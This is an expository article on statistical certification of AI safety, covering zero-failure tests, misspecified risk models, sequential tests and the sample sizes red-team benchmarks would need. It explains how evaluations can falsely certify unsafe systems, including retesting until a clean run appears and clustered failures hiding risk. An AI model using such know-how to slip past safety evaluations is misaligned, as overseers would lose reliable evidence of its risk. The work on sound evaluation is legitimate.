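# Statistical certification of AI safety when the risk model is wrong

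## How a statistical test certifies a model as safe

Statistical certification uses a hypothesis test to decide whether an AI system causes harm rarely enough to be acceptable. An evaluator sets the highest tolerable rate of harm, runs the system on a sample of inputs, and issues a certificate only if a system at or above that rate would rarely produce results that good. The harm may be a dangerous answer from a chatbot, a pedestrian missed by an automatic brake, or success at a task that nobody wants an AI system to be able to do. In each case, the evaluator needs some assumption to infer the underlying rate from a finite sample. If that assumption is false, the error rate stated on the certificate may also be wrong.

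### The two hypotheses and the two errors

Before testing, the evaluator sets a risk limit, $p_0$, which is the highest rate of harm at which a system still counts as acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, meaning that its true rate of harm $p$ is at or above $p_0$. The alternative is that $p$ is below $p_0$. Rejecting the null certifies the system, so the burden of proof is on the claim of safety, and a system with thin or ambiguous data is not certified. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this setup to certify language models in *Noisy but Valid*. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply it to the claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*

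Such a test can wrongly certify a system whose true rate is at or above the limit, which is called a false certification, or fail to certify a safe system. The test's level, usually 5%, is the highest probability of false certification it allows under its assumptions. Its power is the probability that it certifies a given safe system.

Feng and colleagues limit the probability of false certification to a fixed level because that error could put an unsafe model into use, whereas the opposite error keeps a useful model out of use. In the July 2026 preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur quantifies this asymmetry. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as a needless delay should require results that are a hundred times as probable if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. The choice also has a mathematical reason.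 A system barely under the risk limit produces almost the same results as one exactly at the limit, so a test that certifies the second at most 5% of the time can certify the first only slightly more often. An evaluator can therefore cap the probability of false certification for every unsafe system, but can ensure high power only for systems well below the limit.

Some authors reverse these labels. Kaur calls acceptable risk $H_0$ and elevated risk $H_1$. In *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, Scovel and Steinwart (2018) take as their null the claim that a physical system performs well, and their test certifies the system by accepting that claim. Under this labelling, false certification is the type II error, and a type I error rate of 5% limits only the chance of refusing to certify a good system. Scovel and Steinwart bound both errors, so their test still limits the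 chance of false certification. Readers comparing 5% error rates across papers need to check which hypothesis each paper calls the null.

The risk limit is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, so it cannot be derived from statistics. In *Bounding the Black Box*, an April 2026 preprint, Levy and Perl found no numerical limit in the EU AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, China's rules or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Their survey does not cover legal changes made later in 2026. In aviation, by contrast, the probability that a function such as flight control fails must be at most $10^{-9}$ per hour.

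### Counting clean trials

The simplest certification test is the zero-failure test, which certifies a system if and only if it passes a fixed number of trials without a failure. With a risk limit of 1% and a level of 5%, the test needs 299 trials. A system that fails each trial independently with probability 1% passes all $n$ trials with probability $0.99^n$, which is 5.004% at $n = 298$ and 4.954% at $n = 299$. Systems with higher failure rates pass less often (about 0.24% of the time at a true rate of 2%), so the test certifies any unsafe system with probability below 5%. For a general risk limit $p_0$ at the same level, the required number of trials is $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p_0)$ rounded up, or roughly $3/p_0$ when $p_0$ is small.

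A safe system may well fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. That chance rises to 74% at a true rate of 0.1% and 97% at 0.01%. An evaluator who allows one failure must run 473 trials to keep the same confidence level, and would certify the 0.5% system about 32% of the time.

The share of certified systems that are unsafe depends partly on which systems are tested, so the test's 5% level doesn't measure it. Suppose 1,000 systems are given the 299-trial test, half of them unsafe, with a true rate of 1%, and half safe, with a true rate of 0.1%. About 25 of the unsafe systems and 371 of the safe ones pass, so 6% of the certificates are false. If 900 of the 1,000 systems are unsafe, the same test at the same level produces 38% false certificates.

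Lower limits on the failure rate require many more trials. Kaur puts the number of prompts a model must pass without a failure at 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%, 29,956 for 0.01% and 299,572 for 0.001%. The largest of the eight public test suites she examined has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, is long enough for a limit of 1%, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited findings of no dangerous capability rest on too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the zero-failure test would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation for a single machine (worked example).

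### Risk models and misspecification

A risk model is a family of probability distributions, one of which the tester assumes generated the results. The model is parametric if a few numbers are enough to identify one distribution in the family. The 299-trial test already has a parametric risk model. Its model is that trials are independent and share one failure rate, so that rate alone identifies the distribution. Testers adopt stronger models to draw conclusions about failure rates far too small to estimate by counting failures.

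To certify a system with fewer trials, a tester can record a score for each trial instead of only pass or fail. The system fails when the score exceeds a threshold. Levy and Perl propose certifying systems with RoMA, a method that fits a normal curve to such confidence scores, and their case study uses a limit of $10^{-9}$. Under a normal model, the mean and standard deviation determine the whole curve, including the part beyond the threshold, where the tester has no data. For example, suppose 299 scores have an average 6.5 standard deviations below the threshold. If the scores are normal, this is enough to reject a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per trial at the 5% level, whereas counting failures would take three billion trials without a failure. The reduction in trials comes entirely from the assumption about the curve's shape, since none of the 299 scores need be anywhere near the threshold.

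Misspecification means that the true distribution of the results lies outside the risk model. In a slightly modified version of the example, 999 scores in 1,000 follow a normal curve centred eight standard deviations below the threshold, and the remaining one lands beyond it. The true failure rate is then 0.1%, a million times the limit. But a sample of 299 has a 74% chance of containing none of the bad scores. If it contains none, it is a genuine sample from a normal curve, so no check for normality can reveal the problem, and the test almost certainly certifies the AI model as safe. The probability of false certification is therefore at least 74%, although the certificate states 5%.

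The null is misspecified when the system is unsafe but its distribution is not among the unsafe ones the test guards against. The alternative is misspecified when the system is safe but behaves unlike any safe system the tester planned for. In the second case, the test's level remains valid because it concerns only unsafe systems, but the test loses power.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which they say needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The tester chooses one safe failure rate in advance, say 0.1%, and keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each trial, she multiplies the ratio by the probability of the result at 0.1% divided by its probability at the 1% limit. A clean trial multiplies the ratio by about 1.009, a failure divides it by ten, and the system is certified when the ratio reaches 20. A system with a true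 rate of 0.1% eventually reaches 20. A system with a true rate of 0.5% is also safe, but the tester did not plan for that rate, and the system reaches 20 only about 51% of the time, however long she continues (worked example).

Some statisticians would object to calling an error rate broken. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that a wrong model cannot inflate the type I error rate, because that rate presupposes an adequate null model, and that the problem is better called a "type III error". This seems right about the textbook term, but false certification refers to the system's actual risk. A system that fails on one trial in a thousand does so whether or not anyone's model allows for it, and a given test has a definite probability of certifying that system.

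### Three kinds of guarantee

Tests also differ in what they guarantee when the risk model is right. Here $C_n$ is the event that a test certifies after $n$ trials, and $\alpha$ is the test's level. (Feng and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the risk limit and $\zeta$ for the level.) *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) sets out three guarantees for confidence intervals that carry over directly to certification.

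A fixed-sample guarantee requires that $P(C_n) \le \alpha$ for every unsafe distribution in the model and every sample size $n$ chosen in advance. The 299-trial test meets this requirement without approximation.

A large-sample guarantee is weaker. It requires only that $\limsup_{n\to\infty} P(C_n) \le \alpha$, which limits the error rate as the sample grows but doesn't bound it at any particular sample size. Tests based on the central limit theorem, which treats the average of many results as roughly normal, usually have this kind of guarantee. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated intervals based on the theorem for language-model benchmarks and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The worst case for certification is a sample with no failures, because the estimated failure rate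 and its estimated uncertainty are then both zero and the interval shrinks to a point. An evaluator who relied on that interval would certify a system after ten trials without a failure, however low the permitted failure rate, and a system that fails 1% of the time has a 90% chance of producing such a result (worked example).

The third guarantee covers evaluators who do not fix $n$. An anytime-valid test satisfies $P(C_n \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha$, which is equivalent to keeping the error rate at or below $\alpha$ under any stopping rule based on the data so far. Fixed-sample tests lack this guarantee. A developer could start a fresh run of 299 trials after each failed attempt and stop at the first run without a failure. If the true failure rate is 1%, five attempts give a 22% chance of a certificate (worked example), and with unlimited attempts the developer will eventually get one.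 In a preprint review, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a two-group study with no real effect and 100 interim looks at the data. Stopping at the first unadjusted result below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a method built for repeated looks.

The running ratio of the sequential test has the anytime guarantee, meaning that for an unsafe system the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The ratio is a simple case of an e-process, a sequence built on e-values. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null. In the worked example, the sequential test needs 332 clean trials and the fixed plan needs 299, a modest difference that can be larger in other cases. Holmes and Walker (2026),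 in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, argue that existing sequential methods either lose a good deal of power or tie the tester to a rigid schedule of looks at the data. They propose stopping once it is probable enough that the ordinary fixed-sample test would reject the null at its planned sample size.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that finite-sample guarantees need strong assumptions, such as a parametric likelihood or known bounds on the observations, whereas large-sample guarantees need little more than a finite variance. Pass-or-fail results are always bounded, so tests that count them can be exact if the trials are independent. A paper's description of its method does not always make clear which kind of guarantee it provides. Feng and colleagues claim to control false certification in finite samples, but they compute their cut-off from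 a normal quantile and estimated error rates, as is usual in a large-sample approximation, and that formula alone does not establish finite-sample control.

All three inequalities cover only the unsafe distributions inside the risk model. An exact or anytime-valid test can wrongly certify an unsafe system outside it, like the one with a bad score in every thousand, as easily as an approximate test can. A larger sample may not fix this, because the fitted model converges to its pseudo-true parameter, the value at which it is closest to the true distribution, and the closest member of a wrong family may be a safe one.

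## What happens to the error rate as data grow when the risk model is wrong

When a tester's risk model is wrong, whether more data helps depends on where the fitted model settles as the data grow, and on whether the risk it implies there is above or below the allowed limit.

### Where a wrong model settles

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model distribution is from the true one. For a true density $g$ and a model density $f$, it is

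$$D(g\|f)=\int g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx .$$

This is the average of $\log(g/f)$ over data drawn from $g$. It is zero when the two densities are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping $g$ and $f$ generally changes its value. For two normal curves with the same standard deviation, it is half the squared distance between their means, with distance measured in standard deviations.

The divergence matters here because maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a parametric model, ends up minimising it. The method picks the parameter $\theta$ with the highest average log-likelihood over the sample. As the sample grows, that average converges to

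$$E_g[\log f(X|\theta)] = E_g[\log g(X)] - D(g\|f_\theta).$$

The first term on the right does not involve $\theta$, so the best-fitting parameter in the long run is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth, called the pseudo-true parameter, $\theta^*$. It is the true parameter if the family contains the truth. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give this derivation. Peter Huber proved a rigorous version in 1967, and White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, developed the theory and its consequences for testing. White showed that the estimate still converges to a definite limit when the family does not contain the truth, though that limit may be wrong for the quantity of interest.

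Certification concerns the probability of failure. Let $p$ be the true risk and $p^*$ the pseudo-true risk, which is the failure probability under the distribution in the family closest to the truth, the one with parameter $\theta^*$. The two can agree even when the model is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that the closest distribution is often of no interest in itself but can still be the right target for particular tasks. In linear regression with a fixed noise variance, for instance, it gives the best squared-error predictions available within the model. A normal curve fitted to non-normal scores likewise recovers their mean and variance, but it may give the wrong probability of a score beyond a distant threshold, which is the probability a safety test needs.

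These results describe a limit, and an estimate from a realistic sample can be far from it. Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025) show in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* that a tiny share of extreme values can move the closest distribution arbitrarily far. As a worked example, suppose that scores follow a standard normal curve except for one in a million, which lies near ten million, and that the tester fits a normal curve with standard deviation 1. The pseudo-true mean is then 10. But a sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing none of the extreme scores, in which case its average will be close to 0. The tester would need millions of scores to get even a rough estimate of the pseudo-true mean.

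Bayesian methods can also need a lot of data to reach their limit, and can get worse before they reach it. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated regression data in which about half the points lay exactly on the true line and the rest were scattered around it, while the model assumed equal scatter everywhere. As the sample grew, the Bayesian analysis put most of its weight on increasingly complicated curves, although the best available model was the simplest one and had received substantial prior weight. In a version with a single large model, the analysis eventually recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would have needed. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether real data produce the same effect.

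### A normal curve fitted to two kinds of score

A worked example shows how far apart the true and pseudo-true risks can be. Suppose that 99.5% of a system's scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and that the other 0.5% come from $N(6,1)$. The system fails when its score exceeds 4. Nearly all the failures come from the small second group, and the true risk is

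$$p = 0.995\,P(Z>4)+0.005\,P(Z>-2)\approx 0.0049,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

The tester fits a single normal curve. The closest normal curve to any distribution, in the Kullback–Leibler sense, is the one with the same mean and variance. Here the mean is 0.03 and the variance is $1+0.005\times0.995\times 36\approx 1.18$, so the standard deviation is about 1.086. The threshold is 3.66 standard deviations above the mean, which gives $p^*\approx 0.00013$, about 1/38 of the true risk.

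With a risk limit of 0.001, the system's true risk is nearly five times the limit, but the fitted curve puts it at just over an eighth of the limit. Suppose the tester certifies when the estimated distance to the threshold, in standard deviations, exceeds 3.09 (where a normal tail has probability 0.001) by at least 1.645 standard errors. By a large-sample approximation, she certifies this system roughly 89% of the time with 299 scores and over 99% of the time with 1,000, and the probability tends to 1 as the sample grows. The system would pass the 2,995-trial zero-failure test for the same limit about four times in ten million.

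The bad scores raise the fitted variance from 1 to 1.18, but that is too little to push the estimated risk above the limit of 0.001. Even if 1.6% of scores came from the second group, making the true risk nearly 16 times the limit, the closest normal curve would still put the risk below the limit.

A tester can detect that the risk model is wrong by counting failures. A sample of 1,000 contains about five on average, while the fitted curve predicts about 0.13. More data makes this check stronger even as it makes the certificate worse. But the check protects only a tester who runs it and lets it overrule the fitted curve, and it fails when the sample is too small to contain any failures.

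### The possible limits of the false certification rate

The example is one case of a general result. Suppose that the tester estimates the risk as $\hat p$ from her fitted model and certifies if

$$\hat p < p_0 - 1.645\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the standard error that the model implies. Under suitable smoothness conditions, Stanford's derivation shows that the fitted parameter varies around its pseudo-true value in an approximately normal way, and the same then holds for the estimated risk around $p^*$. Its actual standard error, $\tau/\sqrt n$, may differ from the one the model implies. The probability of certification is therefore approximately

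$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,(p_0-p^*)-1.645\,\sigma}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

The true risk $p$ does not appear in this formula. If $p^*$ is below the limit, the first term in the numerator grows without bound as data accumulate, and the probability of certification tends to 1. Every such certificate is false if $p$ is at or above the limit. If $p^*$ is above the limit, the probability tends to 0. With enough data, the test then almost always rejects unsafe systems, but also safe systems whose risk the model overstates.

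The remaining case is $p^*=p_0$, which arises when a model estimates the risk correctly and the system is exactly at the limit. The probability then tends to $\Phi(-1.645\,\sigma/\tau)$, which is 5% if the model also gets the variance right and some other constant if it doesn't.

Suppose, for example, that the limit is four incidents a week and the tester assumes that weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The maximum likelihood estimate of the mean is the sample average, which converges to the true mean even if the counts are not Poisson. *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for a wrong likelihood to estimate means correctly in this way. But the assumed variance can still be wrong. If incidents come in bursts, the weekly count might have a variance of 16 instead of 4,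 so that $\tau=2\sigma$. The false certification rate at the limit is then $\Phi(-0.822)$, or about 20.5%, instead of 5%.

Extending the test from 100 weeks to 10,000 doesn't change this figure, because the tester's margin below the limit shrinks at the same rate as the spread of her estimate. But a wrong variance is a much less serious fault than a wrong risk, because as data grow, the inflated error affects only systems closer and closer to the limit. With 100 weeks of data, a system averaging five incidents a week, again with four times the Poisson variance, would be certified only about 0.15% of the time, and that rate falls towards zero with more data.

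### Correcting the variance

A wrong variance also has a standard remedy, the sandwich estimator, which replaces the variance the model implies with one computed from the data. Let $z(x,\theta)$ be the derivative of the log-likelihood of one observation with respect to the parameter, and $z'$ its second derivative. The variance of $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ tends to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_g[z(X,\theta^*)]}{\big(E_g[z'(X,\theta^*)]\big)^2}.$$

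When the model is correct, the numerator equals minus the expected second derivative, and the expression simplifies to the textbook formula. This equality generally fails if the model is wrong, so the tester has to estimate the numerator and denominator separately. For a Poisson model with mean $\lambda$, $z=x/\lambda-1$ and the expected second derivative is $-1/\lambda$, so the expression reduces to the actual variance of the counts. That variance is 16 in the example, whereas the Poisson formula gives 4.

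The correction doubles the tester's margin. With 100 weeks of data, she now requires an average below about 3.34 incidents instead of 3.67, and the false certification rate at the limit returns to about 5%. However, she needs four times as many weeks of data to reach the precision calculated under the Poisson model. White also compared the two quantities to detect misspecification, because a clear difference between them is evidence that the model is wrong.

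The sandwich estimator gives the correct spread around the pseudo-true value but does not bring that value closer to the truth. In the example with two kinds of score, it would give the tester an accurate standard error for an estimate that converges to 0.00013 when the truth is 0.0049, and the false certification rate would still tend to 1. Its guarantee also holds only in large samples and for sufficiently regular models. Park and colleagues describe counts with mean 4 and variance 18 to which an analyst fits a mixture of two geometric distributions. One geometric distribution already fits these counts well, so the data cannot determine the mixing proportion. The sandwich formula then fails, and the usual interval built on it is meaningless.

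### Model errors that shrink as data accumulate

Testers often improve their models as they collect data, so the error in the risk may shrink as the sample grows. By the formula above, the error has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ for the test to recover its 5% level.

Suppose a faulty log drops one failure in ten. A system that fails 1% of the time, exactly at the limit, then has a recorded failure rate of 0.9%. A tester who tests the recorded failures at a nominal 5% level certifies this system about 9% of the time with 2,000 trials, 25% with 10,000 and 94% with 100,000 (worked example). The error rate rises because the bias stays the same size while the standard error shrinks as trials are added.

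Suppose the tester also improves the log as she collects data, so that it drops one failure in ten at 10,000 trials but only one in a hundred at a million. The bias and the standard error both shrink tenfold, so the bias is still about one standard error and the false certification rate stays at about a quarter. A bias proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ distorts the rate by a fixed amount however much data she collects. If the bias shrinks more slowly than that, the false certification rate again approaches one as the data grow.

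### Choosing between two fixed hypotheses

Some tests do not fit a model at all. They compare two fully specified distributions, one safe and one unsafe, as in the sequential test with its running ratio. The same divergence determines what happens in the long run. If $f_1$ is the safe distribution and $f_0$ the unsafe one, each observation from the true distribution $g$ changes the log of the ratio by an average of

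$$E_g\!\left[\log\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right]=D(g\|f_0)-D(g\|f_1).$$

This is positive when the truth is closer to the safe distribution and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one. In the first case, the ratio eventually exceeds any threshold, so the test is certain to certify the system, even if neither distribution describes it well.

In the earlier sequential test of 0.1% against 1%, a clean trial adds $a=\ln(0.999/0.99)\approx0.00905$ to the log ratio and a failure subtracts $b=\ln 10\approx2.303$. The two balance at a true failure rate of

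$$p^\dagger=\frac{a}{a+b}\approx0.0039,$$

or 0.39%. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, an October 2026 preprint, calls this the indifference rate. He proves that, for independent trials with a constant failure rate, the test eventually certifies every system at or below $p^\dagger$. Above it, the ratio tends to fall, although an early run of clean trials can still produce a certificate.

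The risk limit determines whether certifying a system with a true rate of 0.3% is a mistake. If the limit is 1%, the system is safe and the certificate is correct. If the limit is 0.2%, but the tester set the unsafe hypothesis at 1% because that was a typical bad rate, the system is unsafe and the test is certain to certify it, after about 1,400 trials on average (worked example). The certificate is also certain to mislead anyone who takes it to show that the rate is at most 0.1%. The test rules out only rates at or above its unsafe hypothesis, so that hypothesis has to be set at the risk limit.

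With the limit at 1% and the indifference rate at 0.39%, the test lacks power because it may never certify safe systems whose rates fall between the two. The tester can raise the indifference rate by assuming a higher rate for the safe system when planning the test. Changing that assumed rate from 0.1% to 0.5% raises the indifference rate to about 0.72%, but the shortest possible test then takes 595 clean trials instead of 332.

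Counting failures in a fixed number of trials avoids the problem. Singh proves that, with a small randomisation to hit the level exactly, this test has at least as much power at every failure rate below the limit as any other test of the same level that uses no more trials. A tester with 2,000 trials and a limit of 1% can allow up to 12 failures. She certifies a system with a true rate of 0.5% about 79% of the time (worked example), compared with 51% for the original sequential test.

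### Why the null matters more than the alternative

A short calculation explains the asymmetry between the two hypotheses, in which a wrong alternative costs only power but a wrong null can cost the guarantee itself. If the system really follows the unsafe distribution $f_0$, the expected value of the factor by which one observation multiplies the ratio is

$$\int f_0(x)\,\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx=\int f_1(x)\,dx=1,$$

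for any $f_1$ that puts its probability where $f_0$ does. The safe distribution has dropped out. It could be a guess, or an estimate from separate data, and the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 would still be at most 5%. Park and colleagues note that universal inference, a general method built on this fact, works for any estimated alternative but relies crucially on a correct model.

If the unsafe system's scores follow some other distribution $g$, the expected factor is $\int g f_1/f_0$, which can exceed 1. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a score above 4 is a failure. The tester models a system exactly at the risk limit as $N(1,1)$, which implies a limit of about 0.00135, and a safe system as $N(0,1)$. If the scores did follow $N(1,1)$, the expected factor would be exactly 1. The earlier mixture of 99.5% good and 0.5% bad scores has a true risk of 0.0049, more than three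 times the limit, yet its expected factor is about 2.7. Its mean is 0.03, much closer to the safe model's mean than to the unsafe model's, so the log ratio rises by an average of 0.47 per score. The tester is certain to certify the system, after about eight scores on average (worked example).

A wrong null does not always invalidate the test's error guarantee. Singh shows that in the pass-or-fail version of the test, the guarantee holds if the chance of failure on each trial, given everything that has happened so far, never drops below the limit. The trials need not be independent, and the failure rate need not be constant. An unsafe system whose failures come in clusters can violate this condition, since its chance of failure may be low for long stretches.

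This asymmetry is a problem for certification because the null hypothesis describes unsafe systems. The 5% error rate depends on the description of how a system would behave if it were slightly too dangerous. A developer trying to build a safe system will usually have little data on that, and plenty on how the system behaves when it works. Fitting a parametric family to all the scores gives no protection either, because the same family is then used for both hypotheses.

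### How fast the errors disappear

When a well-chosen likelihood ratio test uses the correct distribution for each hypothesis, both error probabilities fall exponentially with the sample size $n$, roughly as $e^{-nE}$. $E$ is called the error exponent, and a larger exponent means that the error probability falls faster. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) analyzes how the exponents change when the test uses wrong distributions, for independent observations with finitely many possible values.

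The exponent for false certification is the smallest divergence $D(Q\|P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the true unsafe distribution and $Q$ ranges over the observed frequencies that would lead to a certificate. The test's assumed distributions determine which frequencies those are, and their probability depends on $P_0$. If $P_0$ would itself lead to a certificate, the exponent is zero and the error no longer falls exponentially. The true safe distribution does not affect the exponent.

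Small mismatches short of that boundary lower the error exponent more than one might expect. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas show that the worst exponent over all true distributions within a divergence $r$ of the assumed one is approximately $E-\sqrt{r\theta}$, where $\theta$ depends on the assumed distributions and the test's threshold. Because of the square root, the exponent falls fastest when $r$ is close to zero. They also find that a wrong distribution lowers the exponent at least as much as an adversary who can alter the observed frequencies by the same small amount $r$.

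Their numerical example uses rates of 10% and 80%, which can represent how often an unsafe and a safe system pass a demanding set of trials. A test that weighs the two hypotheses equally certifies a system that passes more than about 42% of trials. Its probability of false certification after $n$ trials is approximately $e^{-nE}$, with $E = 0.347$. Within a divergence of 0.01 of the assumed model, the worst unsafe system passes 14.8% of trials instead of 10%, and $E$ drops to 0.215. With 50 trials, the approximation rises from about 3 in 100 million to about 2 in 100,000 (worked example). False certification is then roughly 700 times as likely as the tester would calculate, though still so unlikely that this mismatch would not matter much in practice.

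A sequential test with one threshold for certifying and another for refusing can fail more completely. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas prove that if the true unsafe distribution is closer to the assumed safe one than to the assumed unsafe one, the probability of false certification tends to 1 as both thresholds rise. A tester sets high thresholds to require strong evidence before deciding. With low thresholds, an early run of bad results might lead her to refuse the system, but higher ones make the test run long enough for the log ratio to follow its average drift, which in this case leads to a certificate.

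## Counting failures: tests that assume independent trials

A red-team benchmark is a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and the best possible result is no harmful answers. Certifying a system on that result relies on the binomial model, which assumes that the trials are independent and share one failure rate. Both assumptions can be false, but dependence between trials undermines the certification far more than unequal failure rates do.

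### The evidence in a clean result

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing an unacceptable failure rate $p_u$ with an acceptable one, $p_s = r\,p_u$. She mostly sets $r$ to one half, because a 50% reduction in harm is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A system with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

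$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n .$$

A ratio near 1 means the two systems are almost equally likely to produce the result. For AdvBench's 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds on the two rates would still put the probability of the higher rate at about 44% after a run with no failures.

The regulator described earlier, who wants results a hundred times as probable from a safe system as from an unsafe one, needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. Kaur calculates that reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

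These numbers are about three times those of the 5% zero-failure test, and the longer test has less power. A system that fails 1% of the time passes all 915 trials with probability 0.01%, and a system with half that failure rate passes them with probability 1% (worked example). The second probability is a hundred times the first, but a zero-failure test of this length would still reject 99% of systems with the lower failure rate. Kaur's figures are therefore more useful for weighing a zero-failure result that has already occurred than for planning a test.

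Her more general concept is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a fixed testing budget. Of all possible results, a clean one argues most strongly for safety, so it sets the ceiling in that direction. With at most $N$ trials, a clean result can reach a ratio of $\tau$ only if

$$p_u > \frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}\quad\text{approximately.}$$

For 100,000 prompts, a halved risk and $\tau=0.01$, the boundary is a rate of about 1 in 11,000 (worked example). For rarer harms, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not satisfy the regulator. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise the ceiling, but a better way of provoking harm can. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Three independent campaigns without a success then bring the ratio below 0.01.

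She finds that when the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favour safety, because a system that failed 1% of the time would give about five harmful answers. When the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, a single harmful answer counts against the system and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean run.

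Kaur then compares eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have enough prompts for the zero-failure test at a limit of 1%, but none has enough at 0.1%. A system with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts, and so be falsely certified at that limit, 73.1% of the time. Comparing two models is harder than certifying one. The chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 14.9% to 59.3% across the suites, and an 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model.

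The audit uses only the length of each suite and assumes the harm rates. It also includes XSTest, which measures needless refusals, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice quiz. Neither suite could support a certificate about harmful answers, however long it was.

Both of Kaur's theorems, one for rates above the boundary and one for rates below it, require approximately independent trials. She warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the previous answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (ICML 2026) also assume $n$ independent trials, and from that they derive exact tests and power curves, along with the Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once.

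The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of capabilities tested. An evaluator who publishes ten findings of absence, each with a 1% limit, would need 528 clean trials for each one instead of 299 (worked example). The correction is unnecessary for a single certificate that requires the system to pass all ten tests, because an unsafe system has at least one capability at or above the limit and passes that capability's test at most 5% of the time. The correction is valid however the ten tests depend on one another, but it does not account for dependence among the trials within a test.

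### Unequal failure rates

Some prompts are much harder for a model than others, so the assumption of a single shared failure rate is almost certainly false. For the zero-failure test, this error is harmless as long as the trials are independent. Let trial $i$ fail with probability $p_i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these rates. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, so

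$$\prod_{i=1}^n(1-p_i)\;\le\;\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-p_i)\right)^{\!n}=(1-\bar p)^n .$$

The left side is the true probability of a clean run, and the right side is the probability under the binomial model. A system whose average failure rate is at or above the limit therefore passes no more often than the tester calculated, and less often if the rates differ between prompts. With 300 prompts and an average failure rate of 1%, the binomial model gives a 4.9% chance of a clean run. If six of the prompts each fail half the time and the other 294 never fail, the average is still 1%, but the chance of a clean run is 1.6% (worked example).

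For tests that allow some failures, the variance points the same way. The number of failures has variance

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=n\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2,$$

which is at most the binomial variance, so a large-sample test built on the binomial formula is again cautious.

This argument concerns the average over the prompts in the benchmark. A certificate usually covers other prompts too, so it matters how the tester chose the ones she ran. If she draws each prompt independently at random from the wider population, every trial has the same overall chance of failing and the binomial model is exactly right, however much the prompts vary. But if she picks a template and writes ten prompts from it, the trials are not independent, because a lucky choice of template improves all ten results.

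### Trials that fail together

If a benchmark's 300 prompts come from 30 templates, ten from each, and the ten prompts from a template either all fail or all succeed, the benchmark contains only 30 independent trials. A system at the 1% limit then passes with probability $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, instead of the 4.9% that the tester calculated by assuming 300 independent prompts. A system with twice the permitted failure rate still passes 55% of the time, compared with a calculated 0.2% (worked example).

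Weaker dependence causes a smaller error in the same direction. Suppose each template has its own failure rate $\theta$, with mean $p$ across templates, and its $m$ prompts fail independently at that rate. The probability that none of them fails is $E[(1-\theta)^m]$, which is at least $(1-p)^m$ because $(1-\theta)^m$ is convex in $\theta$. Variation in failure rate between templates therefore makes a clean run more likely, whereas variation between independently tested prompts in a fixed list makes it less likely.

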